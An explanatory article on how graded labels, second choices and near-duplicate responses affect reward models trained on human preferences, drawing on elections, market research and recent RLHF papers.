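
| Method | Exactly right | Within one level |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, symmetric | 29.7% | 72.5% |
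| Margin, thresholds added later | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft label, thresholds added later | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Scaled, thresholds added later | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Always predicting a tie | about 22% | about 55% |

The last row is an estimate based on the mix of labels that Wang and colleagues report for the whole dataset. The ordinal model clearly beats that estimate, so it has learned something about the strength of preferences as well as their order. It did even better on HelpSteer3's validation data, predicting about 55% of labels exactly and 85% to within one level.

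The older methods did worse than always predicting a tie, which suggests a problem with the added thresholds. The researchers fitted them on the same pairs they had used to train the reward models. A model usually has larger gaps between its scores on pairs it was trained on, so thresholds that suit those pairs will be too far apart for new ones. Fitting the thresholds on fresh pairs would better test whether they must be learned during training.

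Another experiment raises doubts about how much the exact grade matters for accuracy. Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved labels one level up or down before training. Even when they changed every label, RewardBench scores stayed between 80.8 and 84.6, compared with 84.3 for clean data. They explain this by saying that the thresholds absorb systematic biases, but random moves in both directions are not systematic. A simpler explanation is that accuracy depends mostly on which response won, and the grade only needs to be roughly right. Moving a label one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses it.

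### Why finer labels save data

Liu and colleagues explain in theory why even rough grades could help. They treat each label as a number $Z$ between 0 and 1 and assume that, on average, it equals the share of the population that prefers the first response:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid x, y_1, y_2] = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

They call this the wisdom of the crowd, after a 1907 report on a contest to guess the weight of an ox. Individual guesses could be far off, but the average of 787 guesses was within a pound of the truth.

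Suppose 80% of people prefer response A. If annotators can answer only 1 (for A) or 0, their labels average 0.8 only if 80% of them say 1. If they can also answer 0.5, the average is still 0.8 if 60% say 1 and 40% say 0.5. If 0.25 and 0.75 are allowed too, 80% could say 0.75 and 20% could say 1. The variance of a single label falls from 0.16 to 0.06 to 0.01 across these three cases, so one label on the finest scale estimates the 80% as precisely as the average of 16 labels that can only be 1 or 0.

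The theorem concerns Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random noise. A lower value gives a tighter bound on how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, graded labels never give higher complexity than binary ones. The result covers the cross-entropy loss used with soft labels, including its DPO form.

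In their experiments, finer labels improved accuracy on RewardBench, which differed from the training data:

| Labels | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| 3 levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| 5 levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

On new pairs from the training dataset, the gain from using five levels instead of two was less than half a point. Liu and colleagues made the labels by randomly rounding a larger reward model's probabilities so that the assumption held exactly. The experiment therefore shows what finer labels could do if annotators were unbiased in this sense, but it doesn't test whether they are.

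The assumption also limits the labels to measuring agreement. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. The plain-language summary of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* uses 60% instead, which would change the target gap from 1.10 to 0.41. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) also measures agreement, estimating soft labels from the share of raters who choose a response. An annotator who follows the instruction should give the corrected typo the strongest grade, because nearly everyone would prefer it.

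Liu and colleagues also prove that all label scales that meet the assumption have the same expected loss for any reward model. With unlimited data, two labels and five would therefore produce the same rewards. Finer labels of this kind produce those rewards with less data, but the rewards are still the ones that win frequencies would give, with the same ambiguity about preference strength.

### Whether a grade means the same on every prompt

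If annotators instead use the grades to say how much better a response is, the labels contain information that win frequencies don't. But a much funnier limerick and medical advice that avoids a fatal dose can both get the top label. Both comparisons then get the same margin, weight, target probability or range between thresholds, depending on which of the four losses is used, even if the medical difference matters 100 times as much.

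Learned thresholds don't solve the problem, because Afsharrad and colleagues fit one set for all prompts and annotators. That set can adapt if everyone avoids the top label, but not if people grade medical answers on one scale and poems on another. Fitting separate thresholds for each subject would measure each gap relative to the noise on that subject, which brings back the assumption that choices are equally noisy everywhere.

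It is unclear how far annotators shift their standards, but Meta's data are weak evidence that they don't shift them completely. As Meta's models improved over 14 batches of comparisons, the share of "negligibly better" labels rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" labels fell. If annotators had graded each pair only relative to other recent pairs, the shares should have stayed roughly constant. However, these data cover one kind of task over time, not different prompts with different stakes.

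Developers could check whether a grade means the same thing across subjects by showing annotators a few pairs from different subjects with the same grade and asking which difference matters more. If annotators consistently chose a medical pair over a pair of limericks, developers would know that the label covers too wide a range and could use the answers to set separate margins or weights. Without such comparisons across prompts, graded labels are most useful for ranking preference strength within one kind of task.

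## Second choices and where support goes when an option is removed

Even a perfectly calibrated grade describes only the gap between the two responses in a pair. It doesn't show which response the annotator would pick from a larger set if their favourite were gone. Developers need to know this fallback choice when a popular kind of response becomes unavailable, for instance because it takes too long to generate or breaks a new safety rule.

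A transfer pattern describes a whole population. It is how the supporters of a removed option divide among the options that remain.

Fallback choices don't measure preference strength, and neither does where support goes when an option is removed. Suppose Dana gives responses A, B and C utilities of 10, 9.9 and 0, while Eli gives them 10, 1 and 0. If A is removed, both fall back on B, but Dana loses 0.1 and Eli loses 9. Fay, with utilities of 10, 0 and 1, prefers A to the next-best response as strongly as Eli does, but falls back on C.

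In a hypothetical election, 40 voters support A, 35 support B and 25 support C. If C withdraws and C's supporters divide in proportion to the support A and B already have, A gains 13.3 votes and B gains 11.7, so A wins 53 to 47. But B wins if more than 15 of C's 25 supporters have B as their second choice. If 20 do, the result is 55 to 45. The first choices are the same in both cases, so they can't show who would win.

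### Transfers on ranked ballots

Some elections record fallback choices directly. In August 2022, Alaska held a special election for the US House of Representatives in which voters could rank the three main candidates, the Democrat Mary Peltola and the Republicans Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. The rules eliminated the candidate with the fewest first choices and moved each of that candidate's ballots to the next name on it. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, reconstructed the full set of rankings:

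| First choice | Ballots | Second choice Begich | Second choice Palin | Second choice Peltola | No second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | 53,810 | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 |
| Palin | 58,973 | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 |
| Peltola | 75,799 | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 |

Begich was eliminated first. Of the Begich voters who named a second choice, 64% named Palin. She would have received 44% if they had split in proportion to the remaining candidates' first-choice votes. Peltola still won, by 51.5% to 48.5%.

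If Palin had dropped out instead, Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 votes to 79,451 on the actual ballots, because 90% of the Palin voters who named a second choice named Begich. With proportional transfers, Peltola would have won by about 58% to 42%.

The ballots don't show how much voters liked their second choices. *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (Clelland, 2023) examines who would have won if people could vote for as many candidates as they liked. In a simple version, the same share of voters in each group also votes for their second choice. Begich wins if that share is above roughly a third, and Peltola wins if it is below. Under this system, the same rankings can produce different winners, depending on how close voters' second choices are to their first.

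Australia's 2025 federal election shows similar patterns on a larger scale. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Two party preferred preference flow* (2025) reports which of the two major parties each smaller party's voters ranked higher. Among first-choice votes for the major parties, Labor had 52.4% and the Coalition 47.6%, so proportional transfer would send 52.4% of every smaller party's votes to Labor. But 88.2% of Green votes went to Labor, while 74.5% of votes for One Nation, a right-wing party, went to the Coalition. The errors from assuming proportional transfer partly cancel in the national two-party total, where Labor received 55.2%, but they would be serious in a district where only the Greens or only One Nation was strong.

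### Second choices in shops

Economists measure transfers to predict what happens when companies merge. If most people who leave one brand would switch to another, a company that owns both can raise prices without losing many customers. The diversion ratio from product $j$ to product $k$ is

$$D_{j\to k} = \frac{\text{customers who switch from } j \text{ to } k}{\text{customers who leave } j}$$

The textbook definition covers customers who leave because of a small price rise. But few customers leave over a small rise, so Britain's competition authority asks shoppers where they would go if their store closed.

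A price rise and a closure can give different answers about where customers go. *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2018) explains that a price rise drives away the customers most sensitive to price, while a closure affects every customer. A developer would face the same difference between making a type of response slightly worse and removing it altogether.

Compiani, Morozov and Seiler (2025), in *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data*, ran an experiment that measured second choices directly. They asked 9,265 people to choose one of ten books, then removed the chosen book and asked them to choose again. The table compares the most common second choice for three of the books with the prediction of a plain logit model, which assumes proportional transfer:

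| First choice | Most common second choice | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dopamine Detox* (self-help) | *Don't Believe Everything You Think* (self-help) | 35.3% | 14.3% |
| *Please Tell Me* (mystery) | *The Inmate* (mystery) | 32.5% | 15.3% |
| *The Ashes & the Star-Cursed King* (fantasy) | *The Serpent & the Wings of Night* (same series) | 27.5% | 8.2% |

The model predicted that readers of *Dopamine Detox* would switch most often to *Please Tell Me*, a mystery that was popular overall. Nobody bought a book, so the choices were hypothetical, but careless answers would probably have weakened the link between first and second choices.

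Transfers can be even more concentrated. In survey data on 53,328 American car buyers, which Conlon, Mortimer and Sarkis (2023), in *Estimating Preferences and Substitution Patterns from Second-Choice Data Alone*, analysed, about 67% of the buyers of one cargo van had another as their second choice. For similar saloon cars, the figure was below 10%. (The survey asked which other cars people had considered, and the researchers took the first car listed as the second choice, which may not always be right.)

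Companies can also observe fallback choices without a survey. *Diversion and the Use of Second-Choice Data* (Mortimer, 2022) mentions experiments that show different search results to different customers. A chatbot developer could similarly leave one option out for some users and see what they choose instead.

### Luce's assumption

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that each option has a positive weight $w$, and that the chance of choosing $x$ from a set $S$ is its share of the total weight:

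$$P(x \mid S) = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{y \in S} w(y)}$$

The ratio of two options' choice probabilities is then $w(x)/w(y)$, whatever else is on offer. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. (Kenneth Arrow's condition of the same name in voting theory concerns voting rules and is a different requirement.)

Under Luce's assumption, a removed option's support goes to the remaining options in proportion to their shares. If option $j$ disappears, the other weights stay the same, so every remaining share grows by the same factor, $1/(1 - P(j \mid S))$. In the election, C's withdrawal multiplies the other shares by $1/0.75$, which takes A from 40% to 53.3% and B from 35% to 46.7%.

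The Bradley–Terry model is Luce's rule for two options, with $w = e^r$, where $r$ is the reward score. The plain logit model extends the same formula to larger sets. It follows if each person adds a personal bias to each option's score, as Sun and colleagues assumed for pairs, and these biases are independent across options and have a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution. The independence assumption causes the trouble with the books, because it means that someone's unusual fondness for one self-help book is unrelated to how much they like another.

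Assuming proportional transfer keeps the model small, because $n$ options need only $n$ scores. An unrestricted table of transfers needs an entry for every ordered pair, or 9,900 entries for 100 options. Proportional transfer is also a reasonable guess when all the options are about equally different from one another, but it fails when some are close substitutes.

### Dog, cat and feline

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, give an example in which "dog", "cat" and "feline" are three guesses at a person's favourite pet. Half the population loves dogs, half loves cats, and nobody cares which word for a cat they get. Every pair splits 50–50, because dog lovers choose "dog" over either word for a cat, cat lovers do the opposite, and everyone picks at random between "cat" and "feline".

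Since every pair is tied, Luce's rule gives the three words equal weights and predicts that each gets a third of the votes when all are on offer. But dog lovers would still choose "dog", so the true shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. No number of pairwise comparisons can reveal the difference, as the table shows with three populations in which every pair is tied:

| Ranking, best to worst | Proportional | Synonyms | Compromise |
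|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat, feline | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| dog, feline, cat | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| cat, feline, dog | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| feline, cat, dog | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| cat, dog, feline | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| feline, dog, cat | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **Share choosing "dog" from all three** | **1/3** | **1/2** | **0** |

The last column makes no sense for synonyms, but it would fit a short, a medium and a long answer, with the medium answer taking the place of "dog". Half the people want the shortest answer and half want the longest, so the medium answer ties with each of the others but is nobody's favourite.

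The share for "dog" can be anything from 0 to 1/2. If every pair is tied, people rank "dog" above one of its two rivals on average, so they must rank it first exactly as often as last.

The populations differ in their transfer patterns as well as their shares. If "cat" is removed, its supporters split evenly between the other two words in the proportional population, all move to "feline" in the synonyms population, and all move to "dog" in the compromise population.

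### Learning fallback choices from sets of three

Adding a three-way choice solves the problem in this example. For any three options, if people choose according to a ranking,

$$P(i \text{ first}, j \text{ second}, k \text{ third}) = P(j \text{ beats } k) - P(j \text{ wins among all three})$$

This holds because $j$ ranks above $k$ in three of the six orders, and $j$ comes first in two of those. For the order cat, dog, feline, the formula gives $\frac12 - \frac13 = \frac16$ in the proportional population, $\frac12 - \frac12 = 0$ in the synonyms population and $\frac12 - 0 = \frac12$ in the compromise population, which matches the table. Developers can therefore work out a population's transfer pattern for three options without asking anyone for a second choice. Different people can answer the two kinds of question, provided both groups are random samples of the same population.

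*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea to study the correlated probit model, in which people's utilities for the options follow a multivariate normal distribution and so can be correlated. For example, if people who like "cat" more than average also tend to like "feline" more than average, the two utilities are positively correlated.

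The paper proves that pairwise comparisons cannot determine these correlations, because for any set of three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations produce the same win rates for every pair. In the simplest case, all the options have the same average utility, so every pair is tied whatever the correlations are. More generally, the win rate of one option over another depends only on the average difference in their utilities divided by the standard deviation of that difference. With three options, there are three such ratios but four unknowns, even after fixing the arbitrary zero and unit of the utility scale.

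Three-way choices reveal what is missing. Suppose the three words have equal averages and variances, and the utility of "dog" is independent of the other two. If the correlation between "cat" and "feline" is $\rho$, the share choosing "dog" from all three is

$$\frac14 + \frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{1+\rho}{2}\right)$$

| Correlation between "cat" and "feline" | Share choosing "dog" |
|---|---|
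| −0.5 | 29% |
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 45% |
| 1 | 50% |

Each share corresponds to a single correlation, so a developer can use the formula to calculate the correlation from the share. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove more generally that the probabilities of the six rankings of every set of three options determine all the averages and correlations in the model.

The result holds only if utilities follow a normal distribution and no two options are perfect substitutes. To guarantee accurate estimates from limited data, the paper also assumes that every ranking of any three options has a probability of at least some positive number $\gamma$. True synonyms violate this assumption, because nobody ranks "dog" between "cat" and "feline". Near-synonyms satisfy it only with a very small $\gamma$, and the number of rankings the theorem requires grows with $1/\gamma^{24}$, so halving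 $\gamma$ multiplies it by about 17 million. This is an upper bound and the real requirement may be far smaller, but the guarantee is weakest for near-duplicates, where proportional transfer is most clearly wrong.

Any method also needs an amount of data that grows with the square of the number of options, so 10,000 responses would require at least on the order of 100 million rankings. A reward model could not estimate the correlation for each pair of responses separately, so it would have to infer correlations from the text, as it already does for scores.

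### Tests of best-of-three data

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested how well each model predicted a person's choice between two options after seeing how that person ranked four others. The logit model learned from pairs, while the probit model learned from either pairs or best-of-three choices. The table gives the median accuracy:

| Data | Logit, pairs | Probit, pairs | Probit, best of three |
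|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, equal averages and correlated tastes | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Simulated, random averages and correlations | 63% | 68% | 71% |
| Sushi (everyone ranked every item) | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Netflix films with at least 100,000 ratings | 62% | 59% | 62% |
| MovieLens films with at least 50,000 ratings | 59% | 55% | 59% |

In the first simulation, someone's choice can be predicted only from their other tastes, and only the model trained on best-of-three data could do it. On real data, best-of-three choices consistently improved the probit model, but the probit rarely outperformed the plain logit, which ignores a person's other rankings. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues explain that some options in these datasets are more popular than others, and that these differences in popularity account for most of what any model can predict.

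Correlations may matter more for choosing which options to offer together. The researchers used each model to choose the best menu of two kinds of sushi. The logit's menu was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which are favourites of largely the same people. The menu from the probit trained on best-of-three choices was sea urchin and ordinary tuna. Sea urchin divides opinion, and people who like it tend to care less for tuna, so more people found their favourite on this menu. The same decision arises when a chatbot shows users several drafts, although none of these experiments used AI responses.

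Collecting two comparisons from each annotator, which separated the populations with different wishes about length and tone, would also separate these two. If each annotator compares "dog" with "cat" and also "dog" with "feline", the developer can count how often "dog" wins both. That happens a third of the time in the proportional population and half the time in the synonyms population. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a related result, that standard estimation methods can't use anonymous comparisons to estimate how much preference strength varies between people, but can if each person supplies two comparisons.

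Sets of three can also be enough under different assumptions. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, model a person who sometimes chooses on impulse, following Luce's rule, and otherwise deliberates and picks the best option. They prove that choices from sets of two and three determine every part of the model.

### Rankings and the Plackett–Luce model

Annotators can also rank several responses at once. A full ranking shows an annotator's first choice and each fallback in order. It also predicts what they would choose from any smaller set, assuming their preferences don't depend on which responses are in the set.

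Much of this information disappears if developers split the ranking into separate pairs. A ranking of four responses becomes six correct comparisons, but the record no longer shows that they came from one person. In the pet-word example, three very different populations produce the same set of tied pairs. The head-to-head results from the Alaskan ballots show that Begich beat Palin with 61% and Peltola with 52.5%, but not that he had the fewest first choices.

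Keeping the rankings whole doesn't help if the model assumes proportional transfer anyway. The usual choice is the Plackett–Luce model, which appeared earlier as part of ResponseRank. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) notes that it is also called the exploded logit, because it treats a ranking as a series of logit choices. Each choice follows Luce's rule with the same weights, so for the election with support of 40, 35 and 25,

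$$P(C, A, B) = \frac{25}{100} \times \frac{40}{75} = 13.3\%, \qquad P(C, B, A) = \frac{25}{100} \times \frac{35}{75} = 11.7\%$$

Under the model, C's supporters must therefore split 53 to 47 in favour of A. If 20 of the 25 actually rank B second, changing the weights to fit those second choices better makes the model fit the first choices worse.

This compromise can produce odd results. Fitting the Plackett–Luce model to unlimited rankings from the synonyms population gives "dog" a weight of 0.78, and "cat" and "feline" a weight of 1 each. The model then predicts that 28% of people choose "dog" from all three, but half do. Everyone who doesn't rank "dog" first ranks it last, and those last places lower its weight. Full rankings give a worse prediction here than the tied pairs, which gave "dog" a third. Similar errors can make reward models produce perverse scores when some responses in a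 set are near-duplicates.

### Models that relax proportional transfer

A mixture model divides the population into groups and applies Luce's rule within each one. Suppose half the voters belong to each of these groups:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Group 2 | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Everyone | 40% | 35% | 25% |

The overall shares are the same as before. But 80% of C's supporters come from group 2, where B is five times as popular as A. If C withdraws, each group's votes transfer in proportion to that group's own preferences, so B gets

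$$0.2 \times \frac{20}{90} + 0.8 \times \frac{50}{60} = 71\%$$

of C's supporters. B now wins 53 to 47, where a single group would have given A the same margin.

Mixture models, which divide voters into groups with different preferences, often fit real ballots much better than a single-group model. *Bayesian mixture of Plackett-Luce models for partially ranked data*, a 2015 paper, analysed American Psychological Association ballots on which voters had ranked two candidates. Using two groups instead of one improved a standard measure of fit from 14,279 to 13,480 (lower is better), even though the measure penalises extra complexity. A third group made it slightly worse. *Mixtures of Experts Models* reports that four groups best fitted a survey of 1,083 people before Ireland's 1997 presidential election, and that group membership depended on age and satisfaction with the government.

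However, a good fit doesn't prove that the groups are real. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) warns that if different mixtures can produce the same rankings, the groups an algorithm finds may be very different from the true ones. This matters more for deciding whose preferences a model should serve than for predicting transfers.

Nested logit takes another approach and groups the options instead of the people. Developers could put "cat" and "feline" in one nest and "dog" in another. A person first chooses a nest, then an option within it, using Luce's rule both times. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets how different the options in a nest are. If all the scores are equal, the share choosing "dog" is

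$$\frac{1}{1 + 2^{\lambda}}$$

This is 1/3 when $\lambda = 1$ (the plain logit) and approaches 1/2 as $\lambda$ falls to 0. Every pair remains tied whatever the value of $\lambda$, so pairwise data can't determine $\lambda$ here either.

The nests also have to group the options correctly. If "cat" is removed, "feline", in the same nest, gains more than its proportional share, but options in other nests still gain in proportion to one another. That may work for books with clear genres, but AI responses can be similar in content, tone or length, and each kind of similarity would suggest different nests.

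The probit model doesn't require grouping the options, since any two can have their own correlation. But it requires estimating $n(n+3)/2$ quantities for $n$ options, before fixing the zero and unit of the scale. For 100 options this is 5,150, compared with 100 scores for the plain logit.

Compiani and colleagues avoid this growth by describing each option with a few numbers taken from its text. They used a language model to turn the books' reviews into lists of numbers, reduced these to a few main dimensions, and let people differ in how much they valued each dimension. The final model used two dimensions, one of which roughly separates fiction from non-fiction. Two books with similar reviews then appeal to similar people, without anyone having to define genres. This is a mixture model with a continuous range of tastes instead of separate groups, and it would suit AI responses because they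 are already text.

The model learned only from first choices and random variation in the books' prices and positions. It predicted second choices with 23% less error than the plain logit, compared with 12% less for a version that used facts such as page count and year of publication. It still underestimated how closely people stick to one kind of book. For readers switching from *Dopamine Detox* to *Don't Believe Everything You Think*, it raised the predicted share from 14% to 27%, but the true share was 35%. For the two fantasy novels from the same series, it predicted 10% instead of 27.5%.

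The plain logit and the review-based model fitted the first choices almost equally well, so even thousands of first choices gave only weak evidence of where support goes when an option is removed. Asking for second choices gives much more direct evidence. As in the book experiment, an annotation interface could remove the chosen response and ask the annotator to choose again. With three responses, this takes one extra click and yields a full ranking, but the annotator also has to read a third response.

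## What reward models get wrong about similar responses

A company whose model drafts replies for customer-service staff may show each employee several drafts and record which one they send. These records take no extra effort to collect, and each is a choice among more than two options. But if a popular answer appears in several versions, a reward model trained on these choices can give its highest score to a less popular answer.

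### How similar responses split the vote

Xu and colleagues use three responses, A₁, A₂ and B, to illustrate the problem. A₁ and A₂ say almost the same thing, and 60% of people prefer either of them to B. The other 40% prefer B. People who like the A responses don't care which one they get, so they split evenly between them. A₁ and A₂ each receive 30% of the choices, and B receives 40%.

For choices from larger sets, reward models usually follow Luce's rule, under which a response's share of the choices is its share of the total of $e^r$. With enough data, the fitted rewards reproduce the observed shares:

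$$\frac{e^{r(A_1)}}{e^{r(A_1)}+e^{r(A_2)}+e^{r(B)}} = 0.3, \qquad \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A_1)}+e^{r(A_2)}+e^{r(B)}} = 0.4$$

Dividing one equation by the other gives

$$r(B) - r(A_1) = \log\frac{0.4}{0.3} = \log\frac{4}{3} \approx 0.29$$

B gets the highest reward, although most people prefer A₁. If annotators had compared only A₁ and B, A₁ would have won 60% of the time, and its reward would have been higher than B's by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41.

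Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert each choice from a larger set into several pairs. The simplest conversion, which pairs the chosen response with each rejected one, doesn't help here. B would beat A₁ in 40 pairs and lose to it in 30, so the gap would still be 0.29. What the data lack is the fallback choice of the people who picked A₁, who would have taken A₂ over B. A full ranking supplies it:

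| What annotators provide | Training method | Lead of A₁ over B |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three | Luce's rule | −0.29 |
| Best of three | Split into pairs | −0.29 |
| Full ranking | Plackett–Luce | 0.69 |
| Full ranking | Split into pairs | 0.41 |
| Separate pairs | Bradley–Terry | 0.41 |

Halpern and colleagues note that developers often split rankings into pairs, which gives the right answer in this example. Fitting the Plackett–Luce model to whole rankings, however, exaggerates A₁'s lead, for the same reason it scored "dog" too low in the pet-word example. With this method, more than 56% of people would have to prefer B for it to score above the two similar responses. Similar responses therefore lower each other's scores when annotators pick only a favourite, but raise them when annotators rank every response and the model is fitted to the whole rankings.

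Xu and colleagues also prove a general condition for the failure. If all responses had the same reward, Luce's rule would predict that each kind of answer wins in proportion to the number of places it fills. A kind of answer therefore earns a higher reward only if people choose it more often than that. Suppose the starting model writes the majority's kind of answer with probability $\zeta$, and annotators choose from $k$ responses at a time. Among the sets that contain both kinds, the majority's kind fills on average a share of

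$$\frac{\zeta-\zeta^k}{1-\zeta^k-(1-\zeta)^k}$$

of the places. If fewer people than this prefer it, both standard RLHF and DPO end up almost always writing the minority's kind of answer as the data grow. The table shows how much support the majority's answer needs:

| Responses per choice | Starting model writes it 80% of the time | Starting model writes it 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
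| 3 | 60% | 65% |
| 4 | 66% | 73% |

A simple majority is always enough with pairs of responses, but with larger sets the majority needed grows as the starting model gets better at writing what most people want, because the popular answer then makes up more of each set. The proof assumes that there are only two kinds of answer and that nobody cares about differences between answers of the same kind.

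### An early test with language models

Xu and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that are now several generations old, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give a short answer, while GPT-4 added some background. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators. For each choice, it favored an informative answer with probability 70% and a concise one with probability 30%. It picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time.

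The researchers built two training sets of 800 queries. In one, each query had one answer from each model, and in the other, each had one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. They trained reward models from a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

The reward model trained on pairs agreed with the simulated annotators about 70% of the time. That is close to the best possible score, since 30% of the annotators' choices differ from the more common choice. The reward model trained on sets of four agreed with them less than 50% of the time, worse than guessing, and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

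Luce's rule explains the reversal. If 30% of people choose the short answer over one informative answer, the rule predicts that only 12.5% will choose it when there are three informative answers. In the data, its share stayed at about 30%. Under the rule, a reward model can fit that share only by giving the short answer a higher reward than each informative one.

The published results come from one prompt and three training runs, though Xu and colleagues say other prompts gave similar results. The experiment shows the failure can happen in a real reward model, but not how often it does. Xu and colleagues also concede that the flaw is "not pronounced" in the most common approach, which trains on pairs.

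### Later work on rankings

Researchers still fit Luce's rule to larger sets of responses. *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a paper on steering language models towards chosen values, fits the Plackett–Luce model to six responses at a time. It argues that fitting many comparisons together smooths out local violations of Luce's assumption, and reports that sets of six reach stable scores faster than pairs on the same budget.

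Smoothing works when the violations shift the scores in random directions, but near-duplicates (responses that say almost the same thing) shift them in the same direction every time. More data would then make the scores more stable but no more accurate.

A mixture model avoids the problem in the 60/40 example, because one group can give high scores to both A₁ and A₂ while the other gives a high score to B. *MoPLEx* (Li and Wang, 2026) fits mixtures of Plackett–Luce models to annotators' rankings. The rankings may not determine the groups if each ranking has fewer than twice as many responses as there are groups, so two groups can require rankings of four responses. Li and Wang therefore lengthen the rankings, for instance with comparisons generated by a language model. On two datasets, their method improved ranking accuracy by an average of 15.2% over a single Plackett–Luce model or a mixture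 of Bradley–Terry models. This is evidence that modelling groups helps, but the improvement may not come from handling near-duplicates better.

### Near-duplicates in ordinary pairs

One weakness of training on pairs is that the reward model's ranking can depend on how many versions of each answer the data contain. This doesn't happen if one set of scores can reproduce every win rate, because a copy of a response has the same win rates as the original and gets the same score. But when annotators disagree, their combined win rates often fit no set of scores. The reward model then ranks responses by their average win rate against the others in the data, as the Borda result showed, and adding versions of an answer can change those averages.

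Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that adding a copy can change which response gets the highest reward. A simplified version of their example uses three descriptions of Paris, which focus on romance, art and food:

| Share of annotators | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 40% | Romance, art, food |
| 30% | Food, romance, art |
| 30% | Art, food, romance |

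If everyone votes for the description they rank higher, romance beats art 70% of the time, art beats food 70% of the time, and food beats romance 60% of the time. Now add a second description of the food, no better or worse than the first, and compare every pair equally often. The fitted rewards, measured from food, are:

| Description | One food description | Two food descriptions |
|---|---|---|
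| Romance | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Art | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Food | 0 | 0 |

Adding a second food description moves the highest reward from romance to art, even though nobody has changed their mind about either. This happens because the new description adds comparisons that art usually wins and romance usually loses. Someone who wanted the model to write about art could exploit this by adding paraphrases about restaurants to the data.

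According to Halpern and colleagues, generated text often contains near-duplicates because a language model concentrates its probability on a few main answers and varies their wording, order or length. The number of versions of an answer that annotators see therefore depends partly on the starting model's tendencies, which are unrelated to what people prefer. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but deciding how to handle responses that differ slightly is harder.

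Procaccia and colleagues tested the effect with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The model wrote the descriptions of Paris and played three types of annotator with preferences like those in the example. They collected 1,000 comparisons among descriptions of romance, art and food, and another 1,000 that also included restaurants. Adding restaurants moved the highest average reward from romance to art, as expected from the arithmetic.

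The researchers designed this population to produce the reversal. They warn that their test doesn't show how common the problem is, and that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might not divide so sharply by topic.

Some less common training methods fail on pairs for another reason. Inclusive learning, which Xu and colleagues analyse, treats the logarithm of a response's probability as its reward. It is meant to make a model express each idea about as often as people prefer it. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea and 40% another. If each idea has ten wordings, the model expresses the more popular idea 60% of the time. But the method only makes each wording of the popular idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other. If the less popular idea has 100 wordings and the popular one still has ten, the odds become 15 to 100, and the popular idea appears only 13% of the time.

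Longer answers have more possible wordings, so inclusive learning would favour them. Standard RLHF avoids this bias because a given reward gap changes the odds between two ideas by the same factor, however many wordings each has.

### Giving less weight to similar responses

Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each response by how different it is from the others, then multiplying the loss for each pair by the weights of both responses. In the Paris example, giving each of the two food descriptions half the usual weight would restore the original rewards exactly, because together they would count as one response.

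To set the weights, the method places each response in a space where similar texts are close together. Developers can get these positions from an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers. A response's weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other response in the data.

The paper illustrates this with responses at three corners of a square. Adding a near-duplicate of the response at (1, 1) changes the weights as follows:

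| Position of response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The near-duplicate takes most of its weight from the original and very little from the other two. The two split their weight unevenly, but this hardly matters if annotators judge them alike. Their combined weight rises slightly, from 0.375 to 0.42, because they are not in exactly the same place. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the change in every reward shrinks to zero as a near-duplicate gets closer to the original, if annotators' preferences change smoothly from one point to the next. When they repeated the Paris test with these weights, adding restaurants barely changed the rewards.

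The guarantee depends on how well similarity is measured. Two answers about a drug may differ only in where the decimal point falls in the dose, and an embedding model might place them close together even though one dose is safe and the other fatal. Preferences would then change sharply between neighbouring points, which breaks the smoothness condition. The method would also give less weight to both answers, and so to the comparison between them, which is the most important one. An embedding that is very sensitive to style could cause the opposite error by treating formal and casual versions of the same answer as different responses.

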